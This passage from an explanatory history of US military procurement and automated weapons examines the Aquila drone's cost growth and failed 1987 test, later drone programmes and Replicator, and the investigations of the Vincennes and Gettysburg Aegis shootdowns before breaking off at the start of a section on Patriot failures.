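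In 1983 the Army decided to launch its Aquila drone from rear areas instead of near the front. Crews in the rear did not need to move nearly as often, but the Army failed to drop the old weight limit and kept the three-hour endurance. The longer flight to the front, together with extra allowances for fuel, threatened to cut the time over the target from two and a half hours to as little as one and a half.

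By 1982 the expected development cost of the Army's Aquila drone had risen from $123 million to $590 million, and the schedule had slipped by 27 months. Problems with the data link caused the first nine months of delay, and the Army's decision to cut a year's funding caused the rest. GAO's *Results of Forthcoming Critical Tests Are Needed* (1984) put the cost of the whole programme at $2.44 billion, up $1.9 billion since 1978. The Army had not looked hard for a cheaper alternative. According to GAO's *Aquila Remotely Piloted Vehicle* (1986), the Army's 1984 study of alternatives left out the lifetime cost of owning each system.

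### What each Aquila would have cost

| | 1978 estimate | 1987 estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | $123 million | $868 million |
| Procurement | $440 million | $1,157 million |
| Aircraft | 780 | 376 |
| Ground control stations | 72 | 53 |

Dividing planned procurement by the number of aircraft gives

1978: $440 million ÷ 780 = $0.56 million

1987: $1,157 million ÷ 376 = $3.08 million

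The cost per aircraft grew to about five and a half times its original level, because the total bill grew 2.6 times while the number of aircraft fell by half. American consumer prices rose by about three-quarters between 1978 and 1987, but even after adjusting for that, the cost per aircraft roughly tripled.

Both results include the cost of launchers, control stations and other ground equipment as well as the aircraft. GAO put the 1987 price of one aircraft with its television sensor at $1.8 million, about half of it for the sensor. At that price, 376 aircraft would have cost $677 million, leaving $480 million for everything else. The Army had cut the number of aircraft by 52 per cent but the number of control stations by only 26 per cent, so the shared cost per aircraft rose.

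### Seven flights out of 105

The Army made 105 flights with the Aquila at Fort Hood, Texas, between January and March 1987 as part of an operational test, in which ordinary soldiers use a system under conditions meant to resemble combat. Only seven flights succeeded, meaning that the crew launched the aircraft on time, completed the flight, found targets, directed artillery at them and recovered the aircraft.

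| Task | Army's criterion | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch within 60 minutes | 80% | 34% |
| Complete the flight and recovery | 70% | 84% |
| Detect a moving group of vehicles | 50% | 22.7% |
| Detect a stationary group of vehicles | 30% | 12.3% |
| Correct ordinary artillery fire on a stationary target | 85% | 39% |

Even an Aquila that met every criterion would usually have failed. GAO multiplied the criteria for an ordinary artillery mission against a stationary target:

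0.80 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.14

Just meeting the criteria would have meant success in 9 to 24 per cent of missions, depending on the type of mission. The crew could attempt more than one mission in a flight, which would have raised the odds somewhat. But the Army had chosen the criterion for each task because it seemed reasonable, without working out the combined chance of success.

The Aquila needed both better launching and better targeting, since fixing either one alone would have left it failing about two-thirds of the time or more. Only 36 of the 105 launches were on time, and all seven successes must have come from those 36, a rate of 19 per cent. If every launch had been on time and the late flights had then succeeded at the same rate, about 20 of the 105 would have succeeded. Perfecting everything except the launch would have raised the total only to 36.

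Aquila operators found only 22 per cent of stationary targets without camouflage and 10 per cent of those under netting. Test officials compared searching with the aircraft to looking at the ground through a soda straw. They thought more methodical searching and better camera angles would have helped, but the degraded video and the camera's limits would have remained.

The test was easier in several ways than a war would have been. Fort Hood's rolling hills had few trees, unlike the central European terrain for which the Army designed the Aquila. All the launches were in daylight, and a fourth person usually helped in a control station built for three. Equipment imitating enemy air defences was present only for the first two weeks. One imitation weapon tracked and locked on to the Aquila, but the mission results included no losses to enemy fire.

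### Who decided what counted as a failure

Army scorers classified 446 incidents involving the Aquila and judged 89 serious enough to stop a mission. They attributed 64 of these to the equipment and 24 to soldiers, and called one an accident. Counting only the equipment failures, testers calculated that the Aquila had a 69 per cent chance of getting through a mission without a serious failure, close to the required 75 per cent. Including the failures attributed to soldiers lowered the figure to 49 per cent.

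GAO's staff attended three of the five scoring conferences, where the contractor's representatives argued for better scores. In one case, a parachute had opened while the aircraft was still on its launcher. The contractor said this could happen only if soldiers had failed to seat a cord properly, and the scorers recorded an operator error without evidence that the soldiers had made that mistake. The scorers also rated two failed launches as less serious after a representative argued that backup aircraft were available, although in one of those cases the crew had tried the backup and found it unusable. Breakdowns that soldiers discovered before the official order to launch did not count.

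The Department of Defense replied that the contractor had no vote and so could not have had undue influence. That is a weak answer, because GAO's complaint was that the people who did vote accepted the contractor's arguments without checking them. The department also blamed most of the trouble on troops who did not yet know how to use the Aquila. Inexperience was part of it, but the soldiers also had faulty manuals and built-in test equipment that located faults correctly only about 38 per cent of the time. The software sometimes sent the aircraft in directions nobody had commanded. The Army expected to need contractors for the harder repairs until 1995.

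The dispute affects the reliability figures much more than the mission result. The Army's testers proposed a more generous count of launches that excluded delays carried over from earlier missions, raising the number on time from 36 to 53. If the additional flights had succeeded at the same 19 per cent rate, the total would have been about ten in 105. A looser standard for artillery fire would have doubled the success rate for that part of the score, from 39 to 78 per cent, by counting any volley with at least one round within 50 metres of the target. The original rule required the volley's average impact to fall within that distance.

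The Army's next test was to measure only target detection. Crews would search smaller areas containing no camouflaged targets, with the Aquila attached to a crewed aeroplane. Like the Navy's piloted flights of Sperry's controls in 1917, the test left out the launch, where many of the failures occurred. By then the Army had spent about $1 billion. Congress withdrew its support, and the programme ended in 1987 or 1988 (GAO gives both dates).

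### Pioneer, the Medium Range UAV, Hunter and DarkStar

After hearing of Israel's successes with drones, the Navy tried to avoid a long development by buying Pioneer, a small drone from a joint Israeli and American venture. It began buying nine systems of eight aircraft each in 1986, for an estimated $87.7 million. Nobody had gathered data on how well the design would work aboard ships. Difficult recoveries and radio interference from other equipment on board caused a significant number of crashes, and the Navy spent another $50 million to reach what it called a "minimum essential capability". Pioneer never met its original requirements, but American forces used it in the Gulf War, Somalia and Bosnia.

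The Medium Range UAV (unmanned aerial vehicle) was a jet drone meant to scout ahead of air strikes. The Navy was responsible for the aircraft and the Air Force for the cameras and data link. The prototype camera package was too big for the space the Navy had left for it. Its estimated development cost had also risen from $164 million to $346 million. The Air Force ended the camera contract in June 1993, and the Department of Defense cancelled the aircraft in October.

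Hunter, a reconnaissance drone for the Army and Navy, was supposed to send back pictures from 200 kilometres away by relaying them through a second Hunter. In 1992 it completed 4 of 11 relay flights. The Defense Department ordered seven systems for $171 million in early 1993, believing that the tests justified limited production. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (1993) found that testers had skipped several important requirements or tested them under unrealistic conditions. The finished systems then had trouble with their engines, software and data links, and a series of crashes grounded them for months. A complete system also did not fit in the number of transport aircraft that the specification allowed. The department let the contract expire in January 1996.

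The main problem with DarkStar, a stealthy drone for heavily defended airspace, was its aerodynamics. It crashed on its second flight, in April 1996, because engineers had modelled them wrongly when designing the flight controls. Correcting the design was slow and expensive. The department ended the project in January 1999, when it still considered DarkStar unstable and expected each aircraft to cost $13.7 million instead of the planned $10 million.

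### GAO's tallies and lessons

In April 1997 Rodrigues told Congress that Pioneer was the only one of eight drone programmes since 1979 that the department had fielded. The department had terminated Aquila, Hunter and the Medium Range UAV. Three others were still in development, and Predator was moving into production. The eight programmes had cost more than $2 billion.

The figure of "one in eight" makes the record look worse than it was, because half of the programmes had not finished. Predator and Global Hawk, a high-altitude drone then in development, both went on to long service, which raises the figure to three in eight.

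Rodrigues drew three lessons. The first was that every added demand makes a drone harder to build, so officials should weigh each one against its effect on the whole programme. He also warned against assuming that a drone already on the market would meet military needs, as the Navy had done with Pioneer. Finally, he reminded Congress that the department is buying control stations, data links, launching equipment and a supply system as well as the aircraft, and said testers should prove that all of these work together before production begins.

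In 1999 GAO counted at least nine cancelled programmes since the Vietnam War:

| Programme | Approximate spending |
| --- | --- |
| Aquila | $1 billion |
| A classified programme | $1 billion |
| Hunter | $700 million |
| Condor | $400 million |
| Medium Range UAV | $210 million |
| Compass Cope | $200 million |
| Compass Dwell | $200 million |
| Amber | $200 million |
| Raptor | $200 million |
| Total | $4.1 billion |

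Aquila and the classified programme account for nearly half of the money. Not all of the spending was wasted, since the department deployed some of its seven Hunter systems in operations over Yugoslavia after cancelling the Hunter programme.

### Predator's trial in Bosnia

GAO contrasted these programmes with Predator. In January 1994 the department ordered ten aircraft for a 30-month demonstration, without committing to production. Predator was based on the Gnat 750, an existing drone whose development the Central Intelligence Agency had paid for. Military users flew Predators over Bosnia in 1995 and 1996, and the department formally committed to buying more only in 1997, after analysing the results.

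The users lost two Predators during the first deployment in 1995, one to hostile fire and one reportedly to engine failure. They also found that its sensors could not see through cloud and that its wings iced up. The manufacturer added a de-icing system and a radar that worked through cloud. The users had learned from real operations which problems mattered, and because mass production had not begun, the department could still afford to fix them.

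GAO credited the method, but Predator also had an easier task than Aquila. It was a much larger aircraft, and in this period it only had to watch and send back pictures. Aquila had to be small enough for four soldiers to carry on their shoulders, yet hold a laser and survive Soviet air defences.

DarkStar and another drone, Outrider, went through the same kind of demonstration and did badly. Outrider could fly at its required range of 200 kilometres for only two hours instead of three to four, and it needed two transport aircraft instead of one. The department declined to buy it without a competition. Of the three demonstrations that had ended by 1999, only Predator's led to a purchase, which is no better than the usual record. This time, however, the department learned of the failures before it had ordered hundreds of aircraft.

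### Did pilots kill unmanned aircraft?

A popular explanation for these disappointments is that military pilots did not want machines to replace them. GAO's *DOD's Use of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Technology Offers Opportunities for Saving Lives* (1981) gave an early version, reporting that the services had been reluctant to use drones and that experts thought the technical problems could be overcome with enough interest. The American Foreign Policy Council's *The Advent Of The UAV Era* (2017) lists unreliable performance and rising costs, but suggests that military leaders' lack of interest may have mattered more.

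The 1981 report is weak evidence that the technology was ready and the services were the obstacle. In testimony that July, GAO (1981) explained that its staff had not evaluated the technology. They had collected the views of military and civilian experts who worked on drones, who had every reason to think so. Six years later, GAO's staff watched a test of Aquila and advised the Army to postpone production.

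In a 2000 doctoral dissertation comparing the services' drone programmes, Thomas Ehrhard used archival records to argue against blaming pilots. Marzluff's history of DASH, much of which draws on that dissertation, shows why the explanation is doubtful. Burke, who championed DASH, came from the destroyer force, and the captains who stopped flying it were also surface officers. Moorer and McDonald, who tried to get it more trainers, were naval aviators. McNamara, who refused the money, was a civilian.

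Some evidence, however, suggests that the Navy itself held drones back. In June 1966 Vice Admiral Paul Ramsey, the Navy's deputy chief for air, told senators that crewed helicopters should take over DASH's work because "in robots, you can't build judgment". Marzluff concludes that the Navy was the greatest obstacle to its own use of drones, by which he means quarrels between its branches and a shortage of committed supporters. He blames surface officers as well as aviators. The Navy's leaders had been similarly divided over the TDR-1 in the Second World War.

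Aquila is even harder for the theory to explain. It was meant to help ground commanders and artillery, so it threatened few pilots' jobs, and the Army kept paying for it through eight years of delays. Officers' indifference probably kept some drone programmes from starting and left others short of money and trained staff, but it does not explain why Aquila's video was poor, why Aquila missed its targets, or why the Medium Range UAV's cameras did not fit.

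### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to help counter China's larger forces. A year later, the department had awarded contracts for 30 hardware and software efforts, involving more than 50 major subcontracts (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator*). The next phase turned to defence against small drones, for which the department planned to seek money in the 2026 budget (Albon, 2024, *Small-drone defense is next in Pentagon's Replicator buying push*). By January 2025, when a new administration was about to take office, *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) was questioning whether the effort would last.

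Replicator's deadline passed in August 2025. That autumn, the American press reported that deliveries numbered in the hundreds, and attributed the shortfall to unreliable drones, high prices, slow production, and difficulty finding software that could coordinate machines from different manufacturers. If those reports are accurate, these were mostly failures of reliability and integration, much like those GAO found in the 1980s and 1990s. But the reports relied on unnamed officials, so they are much weaker evidence than Aquila's test results.

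The Pentagon has since reorganised the work and raised its targets. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command on 30 September 2026 to unify the military's drone operations. The command is not yet operating. Under a separate effort, the Drone Dominance Program, the department plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a competition, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*.

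Deliveries have also grown. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) summarises an official announcement that the American command for the Middle East had received more than 25,000 systems that year, at a cost of about $782 million. But more than 24,000 of them were defences against drones, while only about 1,300 were attack drones and just over 100 were unmanned boats and underwater craft. Three years after Hicks's announcement, the attack drones and unmanned vessels still number fewer than the "thousands" she promised, although deliveries to one regional command are only part of what the department has bought.

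## Investigations of the Aegis shootdowns

Most of the drones that GAO audited were never used in a war, but Aegis, the air-defence system on many American cruisers and destroyers, has been used in several. Its radar and missiles have usually worked. In its two best-documented failures, the crews fired accurately at the wrong aircraft: an Iranian airliner in July 1988 and an American fighter in December 2024.

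### What Aegis automates

Aegis links a long-range radar to computers that can follow several hundred aircraft and missiles almost simultaneously. The computers sort them by rules the crew has entered, match targets with weapons, and run the steps leading to a missile launch. According to Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, the electronics company RCA won the main contract in 1969. The Navy wanted to protect its fleets on the open ocean from massed attacks by Soviet bombers and missiles. Few airliners flew there, and an unidentified aircraft flying fast towards a carrier was probably an enemy.

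The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes did not have Aegis in a fully automatic mode when they shot down the airliner. The main source for that day is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), known as the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. One active rule labelled unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if they flew at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, at least three times the airliner's speed. An operator classified the airliner by hand, and no missile could launch until Captain Will Rogers turned a key. The ship's one working Phalanx gun was in automatic mode but had a hold on firing.

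### The morning of 3 July 1988

Iran and Iraq were in the eighth year of a war in which both attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, and American warships were escorting tankers there. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, American commanders stressed to captains that they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. In late June 1988 Iran moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil flights also used, and intelligence officers warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend.

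Early on 3 July the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw 13 Iranian gunboats, some of which were challenging merchant ships. At about 06:15 Greenwich time one group of gunboats fired at Vincennes's helicopter, and Rogers took both American ships towards the boats at high speed. When his superiors asked whether the boats were leaving, Vincennes replied that they were approaching. The American ships opened fire at 06:43, and Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight.

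Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late, four minutes after the first shots. Investigators later recovered its track from the ship's data tapes.

| Time | Airliner's recorded position | Aboard Vincennes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 feet | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, about 4,000 feet | First radio warning |
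| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports an F-14; a gun jams |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers holds his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports of a descent begin late in this minute |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first missile leaves |
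| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The missile hits |

All 290 people on board died.

The gun battle continued throughout. When a shell jammed in one gun, the ship turned hard at 30 knots so that the other could fire at the boats. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directed the fighting. Rogers kept his own display on the boats, which he considered the more immediate danger.

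### How an airliner became an F-14

IFF (identification friend or foe) is a radio exchange of coded questions and replies. Civil and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner, an Airbus, replied in Mode III with the code 6760 for the whole flight. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II. Yet the ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

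Fogarty's team traced the error to the supervisor's IFF panel. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship, but the panel kept collecting replies from the area around Bandar Abbas because operators had to move the collection window by hand. The Mode II reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, and atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day. The main Aegis computers, which attached each IFF reply to a particular track, never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner. But the supervisor had announced a possible F-14, and another operator had put that label on the large display screens.

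One officer did jump up and say "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers acknowledged him by raising a hand.

The crew also took the pilot's silence as a sign of hostility, though it was weak evidence. Civil pilots did not normally answer on the military distress frequency. This pilot was probably not listening to the international one either, because he was climbing and had to talk to two control centres. The warnings gave a course, speed and altitude, but Fogarty found that they did not make clear which aircraft was meant.

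Rogers received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track information around the room, began reporting that it was descending. Rogers decided to fire about 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report. Three other men afterwards supported the coordinator's account, though possibly not independently, but the tapes show the airliner climbing throughout.

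The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft without Aegis. Its captain saw the aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat because of how far from his ship it would pass, what an F-14 could do against ships, the absence of military radar signals, and what earlier flights had done. Some of his sailors thought it was a commercial flight, and one remembered people shouting about it. This is good evidence that a crew could read the situation correctly, but Sides was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was flying past it and straight toward Vincennes.

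### Stress and "scenario fulfillment"

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that nobody had been negligent. He called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed, to explain the false report that the aircraft was descending. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. By this account, the coordinator reported a descent because he believed an F-14 was attacking and expected an attacking aircraft to descend.

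His behaviour fits this account. He used every gap in the conversation to warn the officers, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, could not logically explain the reports from the coordinator's console, which would have shown the aircraft climbing steadily. The weakness of "scenario fulfillment" is that it fits almost any mistake in the direction people fear. It also doesn't explain the first error, because the supervisor seems to have read his panel correctly while it was receiving signals from the wrong place.

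Fogarty's team also offered a simpler possibility, that someone confused range with altitude. Crist wrote that the coordinator had reported altitude falling by 1,000 feet per mile. Reading the range in miles as altitude in thousands of feet would produce exactly that rate. The coordinator also remembered an altitude of 10,000 feet at 10 miles, when the recorded altitude was 12,950 feet. These matches make the mix-up more likely than "scenario fulfillment" alone, and stress would make such a mistake easier to make.

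That explanation can't account for everyone's memory. Two other men recalled heights of 7,700 and 7,800 feet when the airliner was about 15 miles away and actually at 11,000 feet. The investigators noticed that it fell through 7,800 feet about half a minute after the missile hit, so some witnesses may have misremembered a reading from its fall as one from its approach.

### The other aircraft numbered 4474

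Rogers has a different explanation. Dotterway interviewed him and compared his account with the Fogarty data for a 1992 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*.

American warships shared their radar tracks by radio, and each ship had a block of track numbers. Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474. Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, a number outside its block. The Aegis computers matched the two tracks as one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting the operators. Another American ship then gave 4474 to a Navy A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, and a British destroyer passed that track into the network. According to Rogers, he asked what 4474 was doing, and somebody typed 4474 into a keypad and read out the A-6's descent.

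The tapes partly support this. During the minute after 06:52, one operator selected track 4474 for five seconds and got data for an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Two men remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 or 450 knots, which was close to the A-6's speed. The airliner never flew much faster than 385 knots.

The timing is a serious problem for this explanation. The number 4474 dropped out of the system at about 06:53:40, 40 seconds after that operator selected it. Fogarty's team found that the heights reaching Rogers were still correct at about 06:53:45. A glance at the A-6 could have suggested a descent, but the coordinator can't have been reading the A-6's height off the system as he called out the final miles. The track number also can't explain the F-14 label, which came two minutes earlier.

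Fogarty rejected a mix-up, writing that no two aircraft had shared the track number 4131, but Rogers's claim is about 4474. Fogarty's rejection is also weakened because investigators could not recover what Rogers and the two senior officers beside him had selected on their consoles. Dotterway concluded that confusion between two aircraft mattered more than stress. The record better supports Rogers's description of the track number as one piece of the puzzle.

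### The missing rate of climb

Aegis operators could call up an aircraft's altitude as a number, but the system did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. They had to work that out by comparing readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. The four large screens in front of Rogers could not show current altitude.

At least one engineer had foreseen the danger. Ding interviewed people who had built these systems, and reports that Matt Jaffe, who worked at RCA in the mid-1970s, wanted the display to show the rate of change of altitude. Jaffe, who had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis, recalled "literally screaming at my boss" over the issue, without success.

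Crist thought the display did not need an arrow to show whether the airliner was climbing or descending, because the officer advising Rogers on the air threat could read its altitude on his own console. The altitude rose by more than 1,100 feet between 16 and 12 miles, so two readings would have shown that the aircraft was climbing, but nobody took them. An arrow on the large screen might have saved the airliner, because everyone in the room would have seen that the coordinator was wrong. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the report, recommended examining a similar feature.

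The reviewers disagreed about whether a correct altitude report would have changed the outcome. Crist wrote that the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. The Chairman doubted it, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack, and he thought the crew would have treated an unlabelled contact much as they treated an F-14. His case is weakened because Rogers was weighing the evidence, and two of the items that suggested a hostile aircraft were false. Rogers had already held his fire at 20 miles when his electronic-warfare operators found no signals that confirmed an F-14.

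### Did the development process shut users out?

Ding traces such flaws to the Pentagon's "waterfall" process for buying software. Officials settled the requirements first, contractors then designed and built the system, and users tried it near the end, when changes were expensive. Jaffe described sending the Navy a requirements document and getting a single meeting of a few hours in response. The military software standard that governed Aegis restricted how designers and users could work together to revise the specification.

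Ding contrasts this with two older theories. Normal accident theory holds that complex systems whose parts quickly affect one another will inevitably fail through interactions nobody foresaw, and the recycled track number looks like an example. Ding replies that designers should have foreseen that operators would keep using a number after the computer changed it. High-reliability theory holds that safety depends on the training and habits of the organisation that runs the system. Ding accepts that the Vincennes crew had little experience of using Aegis under pressure, but argues that better sailors would have faced the same displays.

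The theory draws attention to people the official inquiry ignored. By Ding's count, the report mentions Rogers over 70 times and never mentions RCA. The theory also explains the IFF panel well, although Ding does not discuss the panel. A sailor who had used it in a crowded area might well have complained that the listening window stayed behind when the target moved. After the shootdown, Fogarty recommended finding a way to make the window follow the selected aircraft.

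The evidence that a different process would have produced a better display is weaker. It rests largely on the memory of Jaffe, a former user who worked on the contractor's team and lost the argument. More consultation with the Navy might have changed the result, but another manager might also have overruled the users. Fogarty proposed specific changes to a system already at sea, so Ding's further claim that operators found problems in training too late to fix them is too strong.

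### What the captain's choices explain

For the Gulf, Rogers had a trusted officer sit beside him in the combat information centre to run air defence and also handle a radio circuit to headquarters. A less experienced man took the usual air-warfare post. Crist thought this arrangement removed a check on the operators' reports, though he did not blame Rogers for failing to foresee it.

The tapes show that the less experienced officer pressed "engage" four times while the system was prompting him to select a weapon. A missile operator requested a guidance radar more than 20 times before the system assigned one. Those presses delayed the launch, if anything, but they show how poorly matched the men and the consoles were. According to a *Newsweek* investigation that Ding cites, the ship's tactical action officer disliked computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes.

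Rogers also chose to close with the boats, which helped create the confusion in which he had to judge the aircraft. Fogarty considered both the pursuit and the decision to fire correct under the rules. Rogers commanded by listening to his officers instead of reading his own console, so a mistaken report could reach him unchecked. Still, his choices don't explain the IFF panel's false reading, and a captain fighting boats could not have checked everything in under five minutes.

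The regional command's orders were partly to blame. It had told its ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", guidance that Crist committed to correcting. The command's officers also feared suicide attacks from aircraft that behaved normally until the last moment, and knew that military pilots sometimes used civil codes and air routes. An airliner therefore had few ways to look harmless. The fear of deception had much the same effect on Vincennes as a real countermeasure, although nobody was deceiving the ship that morning.

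### Tests in which crews could guess what was coming

Congress had set up an office in 1983 to oversee operational tests, such as the one in which Aquila did badly in 1987. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988), published on 26 July 1988, three weeks after the shootdown, examined the quality of that oversight. Time reported that Aegis was among the six systems in the study. GAO conducted its interviews between September 1987 and March 1988, before the airliner was shot down, so hindsight can't have influenced the answers.

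The most damaging finding, quoted by Ding, was that crews on the Aegis test ranges could work out roughly where a threat would come from, when it would come and what type it would be. Threats came only from a predictable area, and aircraft leaving that area signalled that an attack was about to start. In testimony that September, GAO added that testers of the six systems had not simulated enough combat stress, and that the Pentagon had often altered approved test plans in ways that favoured the weapon.

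A crew that knows when the attack is coming can show that the radar, computers and missiles work together, but it learns little about deciding whether an attack is happening. If nearly everything that flies at the ship during a test is a target, the test also reinforces the habit of treating every approaching aircraft as a target.

Vincennes's training on the way to the Gulf had a similar gap. In May 1988 the crew practised against 17 attacking aircraft in the Philippines, with normal air traffic nearby. They told friends from attackers mainly by Mode IV, a secure IFF reply that only friendly military aircraft can give. Neither an Iranian airliner nor an Iranian fighter can give it, so the method couldn't help Rogers tell one from the other. Over a thousand airliners a week were crossing the Gulf. Fogarty recommended that future missile exercises include drones flying like airliners, close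 to simulated attackers.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Thirty-six years later, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was providing air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthi movement in Yemen had been firing missiles and drones at ships there for over a year. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, after American air strikes on Yemen and a Houthi reply that came sooner than expected, the cruiser fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The first missile destroyed one jet, and its two crew members ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

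The jets looked like anti-ship cruise missiles to Gettysburg's crew. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes several problems that the Navy's investigation found. The cruiser's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks. Its Link 16 network, which shares positions between ships and aircraft, kept dropping out. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage for a helicopter landing and restored it shortly before the shots. The radar plane overhead also had trouble with its radar.

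A new shift had taken over while the jets were returning, and according to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

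Gettysburg's crew had also become unfamiliar with the group they were protecting. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier, and its officers took no part in planning that day's strikes.

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistake | Airliner taken for a fighter | Fighters taken for cruise missiles |
| IFF | Panel picked up another aircraft's reply | Faults hid the jets' friendly identity |
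| Pressure on the crew | Gun battle with small boats | Missile and drone attack |
| Weak point in the team | Inexperienced officer in the air-warfare post | New shift unaware of the IFF fault |
| Official view of the decision to fire | Prudent | Wrong on the information available |

The two shootdowns differ most in how the equipment performed. Vincennes's computers held the correct altitude and IFF code, but the crew failed to relay them to the captain. Gettysburg's equipment was giving its crew bad information. A working IFF would very probably have prevented the second shootdown, so ordinary unreliability explains it better than it explains the one in 1988. But the investigators also found several other signs that the jets were friendly, and a crew that knew its IFF was broken would have had reason to look for them.

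The Navy relieved Gettysburg's captain in January 2025. In its public summary of the causes, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group, but omits the equipment. Officers did discuss the equipment when they briefed reporters. One told The War Zone that the IFF problem extended across the fleet, and another that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis faults.

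These repairs are mixed evidence for Ding's argument. Serious software faults had reached ships in combat, as the theory would predict. But once an accident had made the faults urgent, the Navy and its contractors corrected them in a system that had been in service for four decades.

### Did Aegis underdeliver?

Aegis mostly did not underdeliver as a defence against missiles and aircraft. Air Force Times cites a chart in the Gettysburg investigation showing that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. Over 30 American warships, many of them with Aegis, took part in sustained combat with the Houthis, and no public report records a Houthi hit on any of them before the Gettysburg incident. Aegis cannot be credited with stopping every attack, because some of the weapons would have missed anyway and fighters and guns stopped others. Even so, few systems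 in this history performed as well in as hard a test.

Nobody publishes how many friendly or civil aircraft Aegis crews correctly left alone, so the two shootdowns can't be turned into an error rate. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs pointed out in 1988 that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. By that standard, the system performed as advertised, but the Navy sent it into a narrow sea full of airliners, where a captain had to know what he was shooting at. Fogarty observed that American naval weapons could reach farther, and often react faster, than their sensors could evaluate a target.

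Aegis fell short in sensing what a target was and in getting the information it did have to the person with the key. In 1988 the second problem was easier to fix. A listening window that followed the target and a display that showed whether it was climbing would have removed the two false reports that counted most against Flight 655, without any improvement to the radar. It is uncertain whether Rogers would then have waited. When he turned the key, the airliner would have been overhead in a little under two minutes.

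## Investigations of the Patriot's failures in 1991 and 2003

The US Army's Patriot defends ground sites against aircraft and missiles, as Aegis defends ships, but the Army left more of the firing decision to the computer. In February 1991, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing the three airmen aboard.

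### How a battery decides what to shoot

A Patriot battery has one radar, eight launchers and a van where operators watch the screens. The computer turns a series of radar echoes into a track of an object's height, speed and direction. It then classifies the object by its flight path, its IFF reply and any radio signals it gives off. One possible label is "anti-radiation missile", a weapon that homes in on a radar's own transmissions and so flies straight at the battery.

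CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer picks out threats, but an operator must order each engagement. In automatic mode, as on Aegis, the computer fires unless an operator stops it.

One of the contractor's engineers told John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot from the late 1970s, that the automatic mode's firing logic came from Safeguard (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Safeguard was a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot had to work lower down, where aircraft of all kinds fly and a track is much easier to misread. When the Patriot was fielded in 1984, the Army's official guidance was not to use the automatic mode. CSET reports that by 2002 the guidance had made that mode the default.

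### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran. The Patriot battery guarding the air base there did not engage it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

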